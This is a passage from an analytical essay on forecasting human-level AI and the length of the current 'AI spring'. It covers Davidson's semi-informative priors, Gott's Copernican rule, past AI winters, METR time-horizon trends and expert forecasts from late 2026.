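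The table shows the chance of human-level AI by 2036, given that it had not been developed by 2020. The figures for start dates of 1956 and 2000 are Davidson's, and those for 2012 come from applying his formula to a start date he did not use.

| First-trial probability | Counting from 1956 | Counting from 2000 | Counting from 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace's rule) | 20% | 43% | 64% |
| 1/50 | 12% | 19% | 22% |
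| 1/100 | 8.9% | 12% | 13% |
| 1/300 | 4.2% | 4.8% | 5.0% |
| 1/1000 | 1.5% | 1.5% | 1.6% |

The start date matters so little in the lower rows because someone who expects the task to take centuries learns little from a few decades of failure. Moving the start from 1956 to 2012 removes 56 failures. This cuts the denominator for next year's chance from 66 to 10 under Laplace's rule, but only from 364 to 308 when N is 300. The drop is larger under Laplace's rule because past failures are then the only reason to doubt that success will come next year.

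### Where the 1/300 comes from

The first-trial probability therefore has the most influence on the forecast, and choosing it takes a lot of judgement. Davidson looked at how long other ambitious projects had taken, including technologies that a serious scientific field was trying to build, inventions that transformed work, and famous mathematical conjectures. He settled on a range from 1/1000 to 1/100. At 1/300, a forecaster in 1956 would have given even odds of success within 299 years, or by 2255.

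Others could reasonably start with a much higher first-trial probability, such as 4%. Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022), a guide to the model, gives this figure as Davidson's best guess, probably through confusion with his 4% chance by 2036. A first-trial probability of 4% means even odds within 24 years, which is still less optimistic than Herbert Simon was in 1960. It gives a 15% chance by 2036 counting from 1956 and 33% counting from 2012, so the start date still matters a great deal for an optimist.

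Davidson would reply that the record since 1956 is evidence against the optimists. Someone unsure of the first-trial probability can divide their belief among several values and shift it as the failures come in. If they start with equal belief in 1/10, 1/100 and 1/1000, only about 7% of their belief is still on 1/10 by 2020. With a late start date, there are too few failures to shift their belief much, so the most optimistic values keep most of their weight.

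A forecaster needs a good reason to choose a late start date. Davidson defines the regime start-time as a date before which failure gives very little evidence about the chance of success afterwards. He considers 2000 because a billion dollars could then buy roughly enough computing power to match a human brain. If human-level AI needs that much, nobody could have built it in 1970, and the failures of 1970 are no evidence of how hard it is to build with better machines.

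AlexNet doesn't obviously meet this standard. It showed that a method worked on photographs, which is a good reason to expect faster progress, but the earlier failures are still evidence that the problem is hard. Davidson also considers a stricter condition, that developers have enough computing power to run a brain-sized system for two weeks while they fix its faults. He puts this at about 10^21 operations. Training AlexNet took about 1/2,000 of that, while training Google's 2016 translation program took several times more than that. On this argument, the count should start some years after 2012.

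### Researchers and compute as trials

The start date matters more if a trial is a unit of research effort instead of a year. In one version of Davidson's model, each 1% increase in the total amount of AI research counts as a trial. He assumes the number of AI researchers grows about 11% a year, compared with 4.3% for American research as a whole. Each year of AI research then counts as about 2.6 ordinary years' worth of trials, and the central estimate for 2036 doubles from 4% to 8%.

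The faster pace applies to the past too, so the 64 years since 1956 count as about 164 failures, and a later start date that discards most of them changes the forecast more. Davidson finds that a 2000 start raises the central estimate from 8% to 10%, and the same arithmetic gives about 11% for 2012. With his more optimistic inputs, a 2000 start raises the estimate from 15% to 25%, and a 2012 start would raise it to about 32%.

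In another version, each 1% increase in the compute of the largest training run counts as a trial. The central estimate is about 15%, partly because compute grows so quickly that many trials fit into 16 years, and partly because Davidson gives half the weight to late start dates in this version. The optimistic estimate is 22%, or 28% with a late start alone. His overall estimate is 8%, with a range from 1% to 18%, after combining the versions and allowing for the possibility that human-level AI is impossible.

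The model leaves out evidence of how close AI is to human level, which Davidson lists among its weaknesses. In 2021 he thought this made its near-term estimates too high, because the best systems were clearly far from human level. By 2026 it probably makes them too low. If nobody builds human-level AI by the end of 2026, the yearly version with a first-trial probability of 1/300 gives a 2.6% chance by 2036 counting from 1956, or 3.1% counting from 2012. Both figures are more than a third lower than they were in 2020, because the model treats the six years since then as six more failures, even though AI went from GPT-3 to settling famous open problems in mathematics in that time.

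Davidson presents his estimate as a starting point for people to adjust with other evidence. Adjusting it for the progress since 2020 will probably change it much more than any choice of start date would.

### How long will the spring last?

The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott has a rule for estimating how long something will last from its age alone. In *A grim reckoning*, Gott (1997) recalls visiting the Berlin Wall in 1969, when it was eight years old. Nothing made the timing of his visit special, so he gave himself a 50% chance of having come during the middle half of the wall's life. The wall would last another three times its age if a quarter of its life had passed, and another third of its age if three quarters had. He therefore predicted that it would stand for another 2⅔ to 24 years, and it came down 20 years later.

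Gott first published the general form of the rule in *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects* (1993). This form gives a probability of 1/(1 + Y) that something will last for at least another Y times its present age. The table illustrates this for the current spring, using three possible start dates.

| Start of the spring | Age in 2026 | 50% range for the years remaining | Chance that it ends within ten years |
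|---|---|---|---|
| 1993 | 33 years | 11 to 99 | 23% |
| 2012 | 14 years | 4.7 to 42 | 42% |
| 2022 | 4 years | 1.3 to 12 | 71% |

The start date now has a large effect for the same reason as under Laplace's rule, because both rules use only the length of the record. For something n years old, Gott's chance of an end within k years is k/(n + k). After n years without a success, Laplace's chance of one within the next k years is k/(n + k + 1). A forecaster who moves the start from 1993 to 2012 and trusts both rules will therefore expect human-level AI and the end of the spring sooner, without having learned anything new about either.

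Gott tested the rule on many examples. His *Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program* (2007) reports that the 95% range, from 1/39 to 39 times the present age, was right for 295 of the 312 world leaders in power on the day he published the rule, or about 95%. For a spring that began in 2012, the range runs from about four more months to 546 more years, which is too wide to help someone decide whether to start a PhD.

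The physicist Carlton Caves raises a more serious objection in *Predicting future duration from present age* (2008). He agrees that the rule is right on average for a random collection of things still going on, before anyone looks at their ages. Once the age is known, he argues, one should rule out every total lifetime shorter than that age and rely on existing beliefs about the rest. If AI springs always lasted exactly 20 years, for example, a spring begun in 2012 would have six years left, but Gott's rule would still give a 70% chance that it had more. Caves thinks the rule suits only things with no identifiable time scale. AI has several, such as the time needed to build a data centre, train researchers or spend an investor's money.

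Choosing the start date in hindsight also breaks the rule's basic assumption that the observer arrives at a random moment. Gott says one shouldn't apply the rule to a marriage while attending the wedding, because the guests are there to see it begin. Many people began to ask how long the AI boom would last because ChatGPT had just come out, so a forecast made in early 2023 from a 2022 start has the same problem.

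A 2012 start has a less obvious version of the problem, because people call 2012 the beginning based on what happened afterwards. If neural networks had stalled in 2014, AlexNet would be considered a minor result, and nobody would be estimating the length of the spring it began. Short-lived revivals rarely get a name, so the revivals people apply the rule to have already lasted a while.

Gott accepts that real statistics on lifetimes give better estimates when they exist, but AI has almost none. *The Prospect of an AI Winter* (Grunewald, 2023) gives the traditional dates of the earlier winters as 1974–1980 and 1987–1993. If AI began in 1956, these dates leave one spring of 18 years and another of seven. Any claim that a winter is "overdue" assumes a start date for the current spring. The current spring is longer than both earlier ones if it began in 1993, longer than only the seven-year one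 if it began in 2012, and shorter than both if it began in 2022.

### Must a winter follow?

The simplest historical argument that the current AI spring will end in a winter is that earlier springs did. By the traditional dates, this has happened twice. But if Haigh is right that AI as a whole had no winter in the 1970s, it has happened only once, after the expert-systems boom.

If there were two earlier springs and both ended in winter, Laplace's rule gives a 75% chance that the next one will too. If the years from 1956 to 1987 were one long spring that ended in winter, the chance is 67%. If they were two springs and only the second ended in winter, it is 50%. With so few cases, the differences between these estimates matter little. The estimates also don't indicate when a winter would come, so one in 2028 and one in 2080 would both fit.

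*The 30-Year Cycle In The AI Debate* (2018) argues that the criticism of deep learning at that time repeated two earlier controversies, 30 years apart. A single gap is thin evidence for a cycle. The paper is also about debate over AI, which can return without any loss of money or progress. Corporate investment in AI, for example, grew by 30% in 2019.

A better argument would explain why a boom fails and then check whether the same conditions hold now. Senator does this with the 1980s. Many companies at the time sold "shells", expert systems without knowledge in them. Customers had to supply the rules themselves, which was the expensive part, so shells were not a viable business. None of the four best-known companies in the field survives. Cheaper general-purpose workstations also replaced the special computers that firms such as Symbolics sold for running AI programs.

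The software also failed in familiar ways. Expert systems became unreliable near the limits of their programmed knowledge, lacked common sense and could not learn. Many handled only a small part of someone's job. A program that diagnosed diseases saved doctors little time, since diagnosis is a small part of their work. In a large company, an AI program also had to work closely with the databases the business ran on, but most expert systems were standalone programs.

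Senator sees the same danger in language models. He cites a finding by MIT's NANDA project that 95% of companies' generative AI trials were failing. Research has also concentrated on language models. The number of AAAI papers with large language models in their titles rose from one in 2022 to 264 in 2025. At the 1980 conference, only eight papers had "expert" in their titles.

But the comparison is weakest on the main cause of the earlier failure. Expert systems stalled because people had to enter knowledge by hand and keep it up to date. Language models get theirs from enormous amounts of text, a source that is less reliable but far easier to acquire. Investment is also much larger now, at more than $252 billion in 2024 compared with Senator's figure of around $1 billion in 1985. The special AI computers of the 1980s sold in small numbers, mainly to research laboratories. Today's AI chips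 come from some of the world's richest companies, which could probably survive a few bad years.

Senator describes three ways a boom can end. In "disillusionment", the technology fails to meet inflated expectations and a winter follows. In "realism", the boom deflates slowly as people learn what the technology is good for. In "explosion", the technology meets expectations and transforms the world, as the internet eventually did. He hopes for a slow deflation and thinks it far more likely than the other two endings. Even expert systems partly survived this way, as features of ordinary database software.

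Senator wrote soon after the release of GPT-5 in August 2025, which had made some people more doubtful that larger models would lead to human-level AI. The mathematical results of late 2026 make "explosion" more plausible than it was then. They provide less evidence about whether companies will earn back what they have spent.

### Choosing where a trend begins

Forecasters who extend a trend line have to choose where the data begin, even if they don't name a period. The table shows how much this choice matters for METR's three estimates of how quickly AI's time horizon is growing. It extends each trend from 27 hours, the longest horizon METR reported for public models in November 2026.

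| Data used | Doubling time | Horizon after one year | Horizon after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 196 days | about 100 hours | about 360 hours |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | about 190 hours | about 1,300 hours |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | about 460 hours | about 8,000 hours |

After two years, the forecast horizons range from about nine weeks of full-time work to about four years, a 22-fold difference. Compared with that gap, it hardly matters whether today's horizon is 20 hours or 30.

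One can also test the trends against the recent past. The best horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Over the next 20 months, the slowest trend would have raised it to about nine hours, the middle one to 25 and the fastest to more than 100. The measured horizon was 27 hours, very close to the middle trend. This isn't a fair test, because METR estimated the trends partly from models released during those months and measured the 27 hours on newer tasks. But it suggests that the latest and steepest part of a curve is not always the best guide.

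A short window responds quickly if the pace has changed, as it seems to have done around 2024, but it contains fewer models, so one or two unusual releases can change the slope of the trend line. A long window gives a steadier trend but includes years when laboratories worked differently. Choosing between them requires some idea of why the pace changed. If reasoning models caused the change, a forecaster should start the window at their release and then ask how much longer that method can keep improving.

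A "golden decade" is a particularly risky period to base a forecast on, because people give such names to periods that went unusually well, and these usually overstate the normal rate of progress. OpenAI found that training compute doubled every 3.4 months between 2012 and 2018, but that pace didn't last. A forecast based only on the flat eleven months after GPT-4 would make the opposite mistake, treating a short pause as the normal rate of progress.

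### The winter that people expected in 2018

There was much talk of a coming AI winter from 2018 to 2020. In *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal*, Gary Marcus (2018) warned that another winter was one of the biggest risks of overhyping the field, though he did not forecast one. He thought executives who were investing heavily might be disappointed, especially given how badly programs understood language.

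In *AI winter is well on its way*, Piekniewski (2018) compared an AI winter to a stock market crash, which is almost certain to come but impossible to time, and expected this one "perhaps sooner rather than later". One sign given in the post was that Andrew Ng, a prominent researcher, tweeted 0.8 times a day in 2016 but less than 0.3 times a day in 2018.

The post had better arguments about scaling. Image recognition had stopped improving much once networks used about ten times AlexNet's compute. The newest game-playing programs used vastly more compute, but only because a simulator could produce unlimited practice games. Piekniewski concluded that extra compute helped little without far more data, and that only simulated games could supply that data.

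The first half of this was right, but the second half did not take text into account. Two years later GPT-3, with about 2,900 times as many weights as AlexNet, learned from a huge amount of ordinary writing and could do tasks that nobody had trained it for. Image recognition results had flattened partly because the test had little room left for improvement, so they were a poor guide to what larger networks could do on other tasks.

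Piekniewski's other main example was self-driving cars. An Uber test car had just killed a pedestrian in Arizona, and Nvidia's car could not go ten miles without a human taking over. This criticism held up better, and five years later Grunewald was still explaining why self-driving cars weren't reliable enough for wide use. Driving combines many smaller tasks, and a car has to do nearly all of them well before people will trust it. Even so, the part of AI that disappointed people most had not entered a winter. Grunewald's impression was that investment had hardly declined, with more than $12 billion going to self-driving companies in 2021.

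The post drew nearly 250,000 views. Piekniewski's follow-up, *AI winter - update* (2018), took this popularity as almost proof that something was wrong behind the hype. The popularity showed that many people had doubts, but doubts are common during a boom whether or not it is about to end.

In January 2020 the BBC's *Researchers: Are we on the cusp of an 'AI winter'?* reported a milder version of the same mood. Verena Rieser of Heriot-Watt University described "a general feeling of plateau", and Noel Sharkey of Sheffield University liked the term "AI autumn". Edward Grefenstette of Facebook said the field needed to do better with less data, because more data and computing power would not suit every problem. But Neil Lawrence of Cambridge thought AI was still in its "wonder years", and DeepMind's Koray Kavukcuoglu expected the next decade to bring more general systems.

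GPT-3 and AlphaFold 2 appeared in 2020. Corporate investment in AI more than doubled that year and rose again in 2021. Anyone who assumed the golden decade had ended with the 2010s and planned for less progress and investment in the 2020s would have been badly wrong.

The doubters were reasonable, though, because most of the obvious applications had disappointed people, and the methods that restarted rapid progress were new or untested at that scale. Few researchers can tell which current idea is about to work, and anyone who feels sure in 2026 that progress will continue faces the same difficulty.

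### Money can fall while AI improves

Forecasts of an AI winter are hard to interpret partly because people use the word "winter" for different things. Grunewald defines it as a fall of at least 50% in yearly global investment in AI, and in March 2023 gave it a 5% chance by 2030. Stanford HAI's figures show that corporate investment fell 44% from 2021 to 2023. That is close to a winter by Grunewald's definition, even though ChatGPT and GPT-4 were released in those years.

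Something similar happened in the early 1990s, when money for AI was scarce but statistical methods spread quickly through speech and language research. The reverse happened with expert systems, which companies were still investing in heavily when the methods had nearly reached their limits.

Grunewald was answering the investor William Eden, who had forecast an AI winter on the grounds that AI was too unreliable, would soon run short of computing power and would not be very profitable. Grunewald replied, in part, that AI always seems unreliable at the hardest things it can do, because people pay attention to those. In an earlier test, GPT-3 could not sort any of 50 lists of ten single-digit numbers, even after seeing 32 examples. ChatGPT correctly sorted all five lists that Grunewald tried, but by then hardly anyone cared whether a chatbot could do this.

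Funding and capability still affect each other. At the current rate, training compute grows about 140-fold in three years. If budgets stayed flat and chips kept improving at their recent rate, it would grow only about 3.3-fold. A long funding winter would therefore slow AI down, though probably after a delay, since laboratories would keep the chips and methods they already had. If capability stopped improving, that would also eventually frighten investors. Grunewald thought a winter was more likely to start this way, either because making models larger no longer improved them, because good data ran short, or because models kept failing in situations unlike their training examples.

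In October 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that "the temperature is dropping" on the ground, even though AI companies were still thriving. The research firm Gartner was forecasting worldwide AI spending of nearly $1.5 trillion that year and more than $2 trillion in 2026. Corporate investment in 2025 turned out to be more than double that of 2024.

### What people expected in late 2026

By November 2026 the public argument was mostly about how fast AI would continue to improve. Earlier that year, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. He changed his mind largely because AI advanced so quickly in mathematics.

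This gives a lot of weight to a few months in one subject, mathematics, where answers are unusually easy to check. But much of AI research is writing code and running experiments with measurable results, so it may resemble mathematics more than most work does.

The researcher Ege Erdil expects a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, which Patel published in November 2026, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion, a rapid spiral in which AI improves itself, would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median estimate for full automation was 2040. Even this slower forecast implies a far higher probability by 2036 than Davidson's yearly model gives with any start date, because Erdil and Patel both draw on evidence about current AI that Davidson deliberately left out of his model.

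In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan also expect capabilities to keep improving quickly. They think people and organisations will change more slowly than the technology, and that this slower change will set the pace of its effects. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones.

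Their view allows for a funding winter even as AI capabilities improve. Investors have put money into AI expecting it to change ordinary work, much of which is open-ended. If those changes take 20 years to arrive, investment could fall sharply while AI continues to prove theorems and break records on tests.
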